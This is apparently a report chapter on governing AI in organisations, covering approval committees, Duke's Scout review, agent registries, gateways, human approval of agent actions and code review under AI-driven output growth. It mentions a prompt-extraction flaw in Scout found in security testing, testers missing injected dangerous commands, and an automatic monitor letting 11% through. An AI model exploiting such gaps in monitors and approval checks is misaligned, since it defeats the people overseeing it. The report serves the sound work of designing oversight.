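A year later, innovation at FinCo had almost stopped. The policy was already out of date when the firm finished it. A low-risk prototype of an AI agent, with no sensitive data, took six months to get approved. Employees needed permission from both the legal team and the relevant review committee just to use FinGPT, although the firm had designed it for safe experiments. The risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams, which were separate from the committees, each applied their own criteria without coordinating. On the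 committees, members who looked for risks consistently outnumbered those who argued for new opportunities.

Frustrated teams returned to unapproved tools. Suppliers pitched products directly to managers who were making no progress through official channels. According to van der Meulen and colleagues, shadow AI spread more widely than before, and the board urgently ordered a redesign of the whole approach.

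Monthly meetings explain only a small part of a six-month wait, because a proposal that arrives at a random time waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting, and never much more than a month. The rest must have come from a queue, repeated requests for changes, or the separate reviews by other teams. Van der Meulen and colleagues blame the volume of proposals, which was more than the committees could handle on their fixed schedules. FinCo's risk rating decided which committee would see a proposal, but low-risk proposals still had to go to a committee, so they moved no faster than high-risk ones.

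FinCo is a single case described by its leaders, with no count of unapproved tools before or after the committees began work. Chatbot use was growing almost everywhere in those years, so some of these tools would probably have appeared under a faster process too. Still, a six-month wait would give a team with a deadline an obvious reason to look for another way. Van der Meulen and colleagues do not report whether the redesign worked.

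The paper compares FinCo with another highly regulated organisation, which sorted projects into three tiers. High-risk projects went to a full committee, medium-risk projects could go ahead on self-service platforms with controls already configured, and teams with low-risk projects worked on their own with approved tools. Staff decided the route from simple intake forms that reviewers could read without a meeting. The organisation also merged some of its committees as it learned what worked. FinCo also matched review to risk, but this organisation let lower-risk projects skip the committee entirely. There are no incident figures for this organisation, so the comparison is weaker evidence that a lighter route is equally safe than that it is faster.

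### What happens to a queue

A queue can form quickly when proposals arrive faster than a committee can review them. Suppose 20 proposals arrive each month and the committee can handle 12. The backlog grows by eight a month and reaches 96 after a year, so a new proposal waits eight months. After two years, the wait is 16 months. The committee would have to handle two-thirds more proposals each month just to stop the backlog growing.

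Suppose the organisation approves some categories in advance, such as summarising internal documents with an approved tool, and 60% of proposals fall into them. Twelve of the 20 proposals each month can then start at once, and the other eight go to the committee, which has room to review four more. If the organisation applies the same rule to the backlog, about 38 of the 96 old proposals still need review, and the committee can clear them in roughly ten months.

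The drawback is that misclassified proposals escape review. If 5% of the 144 uses that skip the committee each year belong in a higher tier, about seven risky uses go live unexamined. The committee could use its four spare places a month to check a random sample of pre-approved uses. It would then review a third of these uses and catch two or three of the seven, but it would have no spare places left to reduce the backlog.

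Even if every proposal must go to the committee, high-risk uses can go unreviewed when teams stop waiting for a decision. If teams go ahead without approval on 5% of the 240 proposals a year in this example, there will be 12 unreviewed uses. Some of these may be high-risk, because nobody has sorted them. The backlog would also shrink as these teams left it, so a shorter queue may mean that more teams are skipping review. Van der Meulen and colleagues advise organisations to track the time to a decision alongside risk incidents. Counting abandoned proposals and asking the people behind them what they did instead would also help.

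There is some evidence that real committees are overloaded. Elion (2025) reported in a press release that more than 60% of health-system leaders called their governance resources insufficient, particularly for monitoring and for validation on local data. This evidence is weak because Elion was promoting its own governance toolkit at the time.

A company can also approve people and platforms in advance instead of individual proposals. IBM's Matt Lyteson says in Stack Overflow's *Scaling enterprise AI* that staff once spent two weeks discussing a business case, but can now get a working environment on the company's AI platform, connected to the privacy and ethics reviews, in five or six minutes. IBM also certifies employees who want to build agents, through what it calls an "AI license to drive". These employees have to understand data privacy, security and how to connect to company systems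 without causing outages.

This is IBM's own account of a platform made from products it sells. The five or six minutes cover setting up a place to build an agent, not approving the finished agent for use. Certification checks the builder's knowledge, but a certified employee can still choose a bad use.

### A hospital that asks for more evidence as use spreads

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Duke University's health system approved Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and cites the source of each claim. The paper gives dates, volumes and the evidence required at each stage. Everyone who wrote it works at the Duke institute that built Scout, so this too is an insider's account.

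Scout began with a randomised trial from September to December 2025, in which it cut the time clinicians needed for their tasks by 37.6%. A formal security review began in January 2026. Reviewers examined whether patient data could leave Duke or pass from one patient's record to another's, and whether users could provoke harmful output. Testers failed to extract data across patients, but reviewers found other problems. For example, an unusual character substitution could reveal too much of Scout's hidden instructions, and Duke needed a way to verify the audit logs independently. The institute fixed these problems before the wider launch.

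The security office approved Scout on 3 April. Duke's compliance office and its committee for clinical algorithms gave their confirmation on 27 April, and on 9 July the health system opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts. Users had to complete a short training course to get access. The process took about six months from the start of the security review. FinCo took as long to approve a low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data.

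Duke's staff could keep working while they waited. The institute gave a growing number of clinicians access to Scout under a research protocol that required their written consent, and 867 people had used it before the July launch. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao and colleagues, 2022) explains how Wisconsin divides responsibility between research and care. The AI committee covers tools meant to improve care, the research ethics board covers research, and the two work together so that every AI application falls under one or the other.

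General approval of Scout did not settle what clinicians could ask it to do. Users can save a prompt as a reusable task, such as summarising a hospital stay for a discharge letter. Duke requires more evidence as more people use a saved task.

| Stage | Users | Evidence required | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every output | The user |
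| Trial | About 1–5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patient cases | Local team |
| Limited launch | About 6–20 | At least 30 evaluated runs, which also cover safety; teaching material; results sent to the institute | Local team, with central review |
| Duke Approved | All eligible users | Continuing automated checks of facts and consistency, and audits by a language model | Health-system governance |

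Over about 11 months, Duke staff used 752 saved tasks a total of 15,322 times. Only two tasks completed approval for the whole health system, while the rest stayed with individuals or small groups. Many clinicians probably never wanted to share theirs, so these figures don't show that Duke refused the other 750. A central committee reviewing every saved task would have received nearly 70 a month.

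The test at the trial stage is weak. With five cases, an 85% success threshold requires all five to pass, if each case either passes or fails. A task that gets the facts wrong for one patient in ten would still pass on accuracy 59% of the time (0.9^5). The 30 runs at the next stage are a better test because the same task would produce at least one error about 96% of the time. Yeh and colleagues call their thresholds pragmatic and acknowledge that nobody has validated them independently.

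The stages also apply only to saved prompts, which accounted for 19% of Scout's use. In another 26.5%, staff ran the same unsaved prompt on more than one patient. Clinicians could therefore share a popular prompt by email without anyone evaluating it, although the institute could find it in Scout's logs.

Clinical testing caught an error that a security review would have missed. In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a discharge-summary task found that Scout sometimes misread descriptions of medicine doses and added them up wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The institute instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users. No faulty output from the task had reached a patient's chart.

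At the third stage, local teams send their results to the institute that built Scout. UTS warns against letting a delivery team be the only approver of its own system. Duke partly avoids this because separate offices approved Scout itself and health-system governance approves the most widely used tasks.

### Purchased AI and features that suppliers add

Duke could test and rewrite Scout because it had built the tool, but a hospital that buys an AI tool has to start with what the supplier tells it. The organisation in the hospital association's article sends suppliers a questionnaire about validation, explainability, security, bias testing, model maintenance and how they prevent drift (changes in performance over time). Suppliers answer these questions while trying to make a sale. In the survey the Advisory Board reported, 80% of respondents said that suppliers' AI claims were hard to verify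 without formal governance.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published frameworks, recommends that hospitals check whether an outside algorithm's training data is representative and run their own validation. A supplier may refuse to disclose the training data, but would find it harder to object to a test on the buyer's past cases. The retailer, for instance, could run a supplier's refund agent on 1,000 old requests, with the payment system disconnected, and compare its decisions with those of experienced staff.

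An organisation can ask these questions when it buys a tool, but it may not get the chance when a supplier adds AI to software already in use. *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports that Epic, whose software holds patient records, has put AI into clinical work at thousands of hospitals, most of which did not have to decide deliberately to buy it. The Digital Health Insights article similarly says that intake committees see the clinical tools people propose, while other AI arrives in products that nobody thinks to govern.

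The executive who spoke to HealthLeaders said that about 15% of his organisation's digital health applications openly used AI, and that the share could be 60% a year later. His organisation therefore decided not to run a separate governance structure for AI alongside its existing one for digital tools. Michigan Medicine's committee considers only technology that uses AI and leaves other IT to existing processes. This keeps its workload down, but staff have to know whether a product contains AI, and a software update can change that.

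A category for AI "embedded in an existing approved system" can help if reviewers look at what the new feature does. Suppose a hospital approved its record system for storing notes, and an update lets the system draft replies to patients. The hospital already knows the supplier and its security, so it need not review those again. It still has to decide whether it wants AI-written replies, who will read them before they go out, and what data the feature sends to the supplier. Reviewers also need to know whether the feature is on by default and the hospital can switch it off. A contract that requires notice of new AI features would give them time to find out.

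### What happens after approval

Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) report in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* that German public bodies have strong powers to stop a project before it starts but do much less afterwards. They interviewed six officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. Only one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. The agencies mostly relied on data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility units, usually where the law required them. Some of these units could veto a project.

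In these agencies, project teams went to the specialist units for review when they started a project, processed a new kind of data, moved from a proof of concept to an internal prototype, or added a feature. Once a unit had approved a project or the system was in use, the officials did not generally regard oversight as a continuing process. As with change control, neither a supplier's new model nor a gradual increase in errors would trigger this kind of review.

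The officials often described relations between project teams and compliance units as adversarial. Approval could require several rounds of changes to a project's scope, and some officials reported "self-censorship", or cutting projects back before the compliance units saw them. So the number of formal refusals, such as Wisconsin's single decision not to integrate, can understate how much review changes what people propose, and it does not show whether the parts they removed were the dangerous ones.

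Schmitz and colleagues interviewed only six officials, all recruited through a course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so the interviews cannot show how common any of this is. They propose that departments using AI agents take on more of the oversight, because agents produce too many events for staff to consult a separate unit each time. But the officials said that staff outside digital units often had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw extra duties of this kind as a burden.

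The regulated organisation with three tiers added a mandatory "look back", a periodic review of whether the risk of approved projects had changed, for example because a small trial had become popular. This can catch slow growth that no single event would reveal, but it would not catch a harmful change the week after a review, so an organisation still needs other triggers. At IBM, Lyteson says, staff investigate at once if the share of requests that its IT support agent resolves falls from 82% to 75%. At Duke, every saved task has an identifier and a log of its uses, so the institute can reassess a task after a model change and find users a defect may have affected.

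Re-examining uses later also takes time. In the invented queue, 144 uses a year skip the committee. If the committee re-examined each of them once a year, it would review 12 a month, which is all it can handle. Instead, the organisation could ask each owner whether the users, data, permissions or supplier had changed, and send only the changed uses to the committee. If one in ten had changed, the committee would get a little more than one extra case a month, provided the owners answered accurately.

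## Controls on agents and their actions while they run

Even with monthly reviews, an agent keeps working for weeks between them. Suppose the retailer's committee approves the refund agent in March, after a test on 1,000 old cases. By June the agent has handled thousands of new cases, and in each one a model chose which tool to call and what amount, account and message to enter. The committee approved the task without seeing any of these choices.

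Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that ordinary access controls do not suit AI agents. Companies designed those controls for employees, who join once and stay for years, and for programs whose possible actions an engineer can list by reading the code. An agent may exist for only one task, its next action depends on a model's choice, and anyone who can connect to a model can create one. The paper explains the design of a control system for agents that Oswal and Cadeddu build at their company, Aurite AI. It is not evidence that organisations have adopted the design, which runs only in a few private pilots.

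Permitted actions can also add up to a result that nobody approved. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. Company rules may allow each action, yet together they can leak the material. Tallam works for an AI company too, but people who run such systems describe the same problem. In TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice*, Michael Privat, chief data and engineering officer at the health-care services firm Availity, says that every decision in a chain can look reasonable while the whole chain goes wrong.

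An agent can also stay in use after the conditions under which someone approved it have changed. David Baum, who runs a company that sells agent governance software, describes a common case in TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*. A developer builds an agent that does real work, then moves to another job and forgets to turn it off. The agent keeps running while the model behind it changes or somebody alters the permissions of the account it uses.

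### What admission control means in computing

Kubernetes, open-source software that organisations use to run programs across many machines, uses admission control. A person or program that wants to change something sends a request to a central server, which first establishes who sent it (authentication) and then whether that sender may make that kind of change (authorisation). The Kubernetes documentation defines an admission controller as code that intercepts the request after those two steps and before the server saves the change.

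Authorisation checks the sender, the action and the object. An admission controller can also check the contents of what the sender wants to create or change, according to the guide to access control in Kubernetes. For example, an engineer might be authorised to start programs in a project, but an admission controller could still reject a program that requests more computing power than the project allows. In the retailer's case, authorisation would confirm that the refund agent may issue refunds, and admission control would stop a £400 refund on a £40 order.

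Kubernetes runs these controllers in two phases. Controllers in the first phase may alter a request, for instance by filling in a missing setting. Those in the second phase accept or reject the resulting request. A rejection in either phase stops the request. In authorisation, by contrast, one approval is enough even if other modules decline.

In Kubernetes, admission control doesn't check requests that only read data. A company that builds a similar control for agents has to check some reads too, or prevent them through the agent's permissions, because an agent that reads a customer's bank details without good reason has already done some harm.

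### The registry entry and the owner

A company can only control agents it knows about, so it first needs an agent registry, which lists the agents with their owners, permissions and status. The Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security non-profit, suggests that a registry should show where each agent runs, which systems it can reach, what credentials it holds, and who approved and owns it. The refund agent's entry should also give its spending limit, model version and the date its approval expires, so that software can compare them with what the agent is doing.

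Most organisations don't have a real-time registry of their agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 21% had one and 32% kept records that were not real-time. Another 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none, and 9% were unsure. The survey's sponsor, Strata, sells identity management software, so it benefits if readers find these numbers alarming.

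The registry figures are somewhat less alarming because not every organisation had agents. Only 40% had agents in production, and another 31% were testing them. If all the registries belonged to that 71%, about three-quarters of the organisations with agents kept some record, and about 30% kept one in real time. This is the most favourable estimate, since some organisations may have built a registry before their first agent.

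News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that only 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries said they had a mature governance model for agents. The figure for registries is also 21%, but the two questions differ and the match is a coincidence. Respondents judged for themselves whether their governance model was mature, whereas the existence of a registry is a matter of fact.

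Registries also miss agents that nobody entered. A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports that 82% of organisations in another of its surveys had agents they did not know about. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* adds that 68% of the 418 respondents felt confident that they could monitor agents. The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation and scripting environments. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey.

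Oswal and Cadeddu suggest looking for such agents by comparing the company's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued. A running program with a valid credential but no matching code needs urgent attention, while code for an agent that nobody ever started is harmless. Oswal and Cadeddu have written a tool that scans for agents but have not yet connected it to their own control system.

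Each entry needs an owner who can act on it. The refund agent's owner can suspend it, and also keeps the entry up to date, approves any new permission, arranges for someone to answer escalated requests, and retires the agent when the retailer no longer needs it. Retirement is easy to neglect because an idle agent causes no complaints but still has access to the payment system. Only 21% of the organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

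Companies often leave it unclear who must answer for an agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. When an agent did something unintended, 28% of organisations held security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners, while 15% of respondents were unsure. IBM's advice to name a business leader is therefore far from common practice, although IT staff may not know what business departments have agreed. The answers also refer to whole departments, and a department can't suspend an agent outside working hours unless somebody in it is on call.

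### A separate identity and limited permissions

If the refund agent logs in with the customer service manager's password, the payment log will list the agent's refunds under the manager's name. If the agent has a separate identity, the company can tell the agent's actions from the manager's and withdraw the agent's access without locking the manager out.

In the survey of 228 professionals, who could choose several answers, 36% of organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 52% used an application's identity, 43% a shared account and 31% a human user's identity. An application's identity may be good enough if only one agent uses it. Shared accounts and human users' identities make it hard to tell who did what, which fits the finding in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68% of organisations could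 not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, or APRA (2026), which has no product to sell, found similar evidence. It supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and in late 2025 it examined how a selected group of large ones used AI. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* quotes its conclusion that identity and access management had "not yet adjusted to non-human actors such as AI agents". According to techpartner.news' *APRA warns super funds about AI-related risk management and governance*, APRA now expects an inventory of AI tools and use cases, with clear ownership throughout their life.

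In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the computing platform verifies an agent's identity by checking facts the agent cannot choose, such as where it is running, and then issues a credential that expires within minutes. The company can cut the agent off by not renewing the credential. Many companies still rely on credentials that last until somebody changes them. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 44% of respondents to the survey Strata sponsored used or planned to use fixed access keys for agents.

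An identity is only useful for control if the company attaches narrow permissions to it. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to read staff records. Tallam proposes that when an agent hands part of its work to another, the second agent should hold only the powers that every person and agent before it in the chain also held. A manager who may refund £500 could then delegate to an agent limited to £50, and no agent further down could refund more than £50. Most of the 228 survey respondents said agents often receive more access than their tasks require.

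Generous access is attractive because nobody has to keep adjusting it. The alternative is a sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from everything else. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, writes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that a sandbox is safe, but staff have to configure it again for each new capability.

### The gateway and its decision

Permissions alone would let the refund agent pay any customer up to its limit. A gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, can examine each payment. Oswal and Cadeddu stress that the gateway must examine the details of each request, because a rule that gives an agent access to the payment system doesn't specify which payments it may make. They also want the check to run outside the agent's own program. Otherwise the team that builds the agent can weaken the check to meet its deadline, and one fault can disable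 both the agent and the check.

In one example, a customer-support agent is about to email a summary to another company. The model picks the email tool and writes the recipient, subject and text. Before the email is sent, the agent submits the proposed action to a gateway over a connection that proves the agent's identity. The gateway compares the action with the company's policy, checks whether somebody has switched the agent off, and returns a permission or a refusal. Because it makes these checks on every request, the owner can halt an agent from its next action onwards.

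An agent may also attempt an action that none of the company's rules cover. The gateway blocks it and records the type of action and the names of the data fields, but not the data itself, because nobody has yet decided which data is sensitive. The owner can then write a rule or leave the action blocked. The company therefore doesn't have to foresee every action before it starts using an agent, although a new agent will probably have many actions blocked in its first weeks.

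Simply allowing or refusing a request is sometimes too crude. Tallam adds other responses, including changing the request, deferring it until a condition is met, undoing the action afterwards, and escalating the request to a person. The retailer's gateway could defer a refund until the warehouse has scanned the returned shoes, which takes up nobody's time. Undoing a refund is less dependable, because the customer may have spent the money.

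A company can assemble these parts from existing products. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists registries, gateways and agent identities among the products of the large cloud suppliers. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that these parts slow agents down, because each action has to wait for a trip across the network, a policy decision and the writing of a record. In Tallam's prototype the policy decision took less than ten microseconds, so the network and the record probably account for most of the wait. If a check took 50 milliseconds, a customer waiting for one refund would not notice, but an agent that made 500 calls for one task would lose 25 seconds.

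Each agent also needs a helper program running alongside it to obtain and renew its credential. Oswal and Cadeddu call this the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. An agent needs several times as much code to work with the gateway as it does without it, though the company can reuse most of that code for its next agents.

The most serious problem arises when the gateway itself fails. Their design refuses every request it cannot check, so an outage at the gateway stops all the agents behind it. Kubernetes lets the administrator choose whether to reject or allow a request when an outside check fails to complete. The default is to reject it, but Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends allowing the request if the check is one that alters requests and a later check examines the result. The retailer could similarly stop all refunds during an outage while the agent goes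 on answering questions about delivery dates.

The Kubernetes guide also warns that a check can block its own recovery. If the machine running the check fails, the software tries to restart the check on another machine, but the check may reject the restart for breaking one of its rules. A company therefore needs someone who can restore a gateway without passing its checks.

These controls are not worthwhile for every agent. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough when the agent's actions are few and known in advance, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody outside will need proof of what it did.

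### When a person decides

Organisations mostly require human decisions only for riskier actions. In the survey of 418 professionals, 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and required a person for higher-risk ones, 24% involved a person in most tasks, and 13% ran agents with full autonomy. When an agent went beyond its defined scope, 38% required a person's approval, 24% required a log entry, and 11% blocked the action automatically. A log entry alone cannot prevent an action, because people read it afterwards.

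Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Asked about virtual agents and conversational AI, 59% said these systems could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without approval. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported that they had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

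Organisations may also be changing their views on how much to let agents do, but the evidence is weak. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares two monthly surveys by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% allowed agents to make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow this within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Company policies rarely change that much in a month, so a different mix of respondents may explain much of the fall.

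The retailer can decide which actions a person should review by comparing the cost of a review with what it is likely to save. Suppose a reviewer costs £20 an hour and needs three minutes, so each review costs £1. Suppose also that 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, reviewers notice half of the errors, and the retailer never recovers a wrong payment. Reviewing a £50 refund then saves 25p on average (£50 × 0.01 × 0.5), which is less than the £1 cost. A review saves more than it costs, on average, only for refunds above £200.

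The retailer needs tests besides the amount of money. It might escalate every refusal that affects a customer's legal rights, whatever the amount, and every payment to an account that doesn't match the order. It also needs a running total for each customer, because ten refunds of £40 would each fall below a £200 threshold but add up to £400.

The rule determines how much work the reviewers get. If the company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and the gateway escalates 2% of them, reviewers have 200 decisions to make. At three minutes each, those take ten hours, so the company needs two reviewers who can each spend five hours a day on them. Escalating 4% would require four. At 2%, a manager with only one reviewer could keep up by allowing a minute and a half per decision, but the reviewer might then stop opening the order record.

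Even good reviewers would see only the errors in actions escalated to them. If 1% of the escalated actions and 0.1% of the rest were wrong, reviewers would see two errors a day and miss about ten. Those ten should be minor if the escalation rule is well designed. An agent that works through the night can also leave customers waiting until morning for an answer if no reviewer is working.

### What approval rates show

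The best published data on how people handle such requests comes from Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present human review unfavourably.

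The 97% approval rate alone does not show that people were careless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, close to the 100% approved by a reviewer who never reads anything. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous and counting how many of those the reviewer stopped.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as one would expect if people stop reading. Engineers might be more careful with their company's systems, since the testers had no project of their own at risk. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made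 them more careful than usual.

If the retailer's reviewers caught errors at that rate, a review would pay for itself only on refunds above about £735 (£1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.136)), so the £200 threshold would be far too low. The retailer could measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by inserting a few wrong refunds among the real ones and cancelling any that they approve.

Claude Code also presents plans for approval before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of them. Many of these users probably disliked the approach and saw no danger in it, but they must have read the plan to object to it. Companies may get more careful decisions by asking people to approve a whole piece of work once, in plain language, than by asking them to approve each command.

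The approval rate also leaves out people who avoided the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned on a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, uses a second program to judge each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so interrupting people for approval would have added little protection, and 110 dangerous commands would still have passed both checks. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

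It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and an AI model graded the harm.

Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because repeated permission requests were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks altogether. According to Anthropic, about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal by the automatic check. This figure doesn't measure how many of the blocked actions would have done harm. Auto mode returns the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session.

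Some users keep human review for work that affects colleagues. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* had built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person through Slack, but dropped it when auto mode appeared. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews another engineer's code on his behalf, he turns it off and reads each comment himself.

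### The record of each decision

The company needs a record that lets someone reconstruct a decision later, whoever made it. For the refund agent, the record would include the agent's identity, the order, the amount, the rule that applied, the decision and the name of any person who approved it. Sure would also record which version of each source an AI system consulted. If the agent refused refunds under last year's policy, staff could use the version number to identify the mistake and find the other customers it affected.

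Because rules change as well as sources, Oswal and Cadeddu keep every old version of a rule and link each record to the version in force at the time. Each record carries a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later changes can be detected. Someone who controlled both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the whole series, but anyone with an earlier copy could notice.

Few companies can follow an agent's actions this closely. Only 28% of the organisations in the Strata survey could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their computing environments. Baum gives Brex, a payments company, as an example of good practice. Its engineers built their own tool for monitoring agents and made it open source. He says they did so partly because large customers wanted to see what the agents were doing.

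A company can also wrongly believe that its records are good. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that the program meant to verify their own records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. It reported a problem only if it found one, so being disconnected looked the same as finding no errors.

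## Checking AI output before anyone relies on it

A gateway can stop a refund from going to the wrong account, but it may let through a letter that wrongly tells a customer she has no right to a refund. The letter does harm only when she reads it and drops her claim, so the retailer has time to check it first. The retailer has to decide who or what checks the letters, how many to check, and who is responsible for mistakes the checks miss.

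### Five ways to check

The main methods differ in what they catch and whose time they take. The last column of the table gives a sensible way to divide responsibility, not a legal rule.

| Method | What it catches best | What it costs | Who answers for a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human review | Errors that someone who knows the subject can see by consulting the source records | Staff time for every output | The reviewer, together with whoever produced the output |
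| Senior sign-off | Poor judgement and effects on other teams or systems | Time from the people who have least of it, and delay | The senior person who signed |
| Sampling | Repeated mistakes and changes in the error rate | A small, predictable amount of staff time | The manager who decided how much to sample |
| Automated tests | Breaches of requirements that somebody wrote down | Work to write and maintain the tests, then very little per output | The team that owns the tests |
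| Review by another AI system | Many faults in text or code, on every output | Computing charges and time spent on false alarms | The manager who chose to rely on it |

Human review works badly when the reviewer sees only the output. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes researchers who selected a set of papers and had an AI model write a review of them. The review seemed competent at first, but the model had left out eleven of the assigned papers. A reader can't detect this from the text alone, but comparing the review with the list of papers reveals it at once, and a short program could do that.

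An automated test has the opposite weakness, because it checks only what somebody thought to specify. The retailer could test whether the amount in each letter matches the order record and whether the letter quotes the current refund policy. A letter that quotes the right policy but applies it wrongly would still pass. Tests are also less reliable if the AI system that wrote the code also wrote the tests, since it may have built the same misunderstanding into both.

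Sampling saves money but lets most errors through. Suppose the refund agent writes 1,000 letters a month and 50 of them are wrong. At £1 a review, reading them all costs £1,000. A random sample of 100 costs £100 and contains about five of the wrong letters, so about 45 others reach customers. Sampling is more useful for noticing that the agent has got worse, but 100 letters are too few even for that. A sample of that size could easily contain anywhere from one to ten errors. If the error rate doubled, it would contain ten on average, which the manager could mistake for bad luck. The change would be easier to see in a sample of 400, which would contain about 20 errors at the old rate, and rarely more than 30, but about 40 at the new rate.

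*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects or blocks a single output, from systemic oversight, in which somebody watches many outputs and changes the system. For example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report on one patient, while a designer provides systemic oversight by noticing that the tool's performance is drifting and retraining it. Sampling is mostly systemic oversight, so it protects future customers better than current ones.

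Gaube and colleagues also warn against oversight that makes people responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Senior sign-off can easily become this kind of oversight. A senior engineer who approves a change can be blamed if it causes harm, but one with 30 changes to approve in a morning has little time to check them.

### When output doubles

Suppose the retailer's staff read all 1,000 letters and catch 80% of the errors. Of the 50 wrong letters, ten reach customers. The retailer then extends the agent to more products, and the same staff now have to check 2,000 letters a month. They have half as long for each letter, and they catch only 60% of the errors. There are now 100 wrong letters, of which 40 reach customers.

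Output has doubled and the number of harmful letters has quadrupled, although the agent is as accurate as before. The retailer's statistics could even look better, because reviewers now catch 60 errors a month, up from 40. To get back to ten missed errors, reviewers would have to catch 90% of errors, or the agent's error rate would have to fall from 5% to 1.25%.

A real software company went through a doubling of this kind. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses and gives its engineers AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the author merges it into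 the main version.

The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs showing who used the AI tools and when. They measured how developers' monthly output changed after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This comparison covered the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, 113 of whom never used the tools, according to the logs.

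Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably does not account for all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the effect, because developers chose when and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

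Reviewers therefore had more changes to review and more to read in each one. The firm's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Humans approved about half without comment throughout the period. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from around 19% to 84%.

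These percentages don't show how much the total grew, from every 100 pull requests at the start to about 310 by the end. Over the same period, the number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to roughly 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but much more slowly than the total. Reviewers may read code carefully and approve it without comment, so the smaller share with comments doesn't prove that they had stopped reading.

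He and colleagues looked for damage by measuring reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Pull request authors fixed bugs more often in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, by 5.3 percentage points, but they also opened new features more often, by 4.8 points. This suggests they were mostly just busier.

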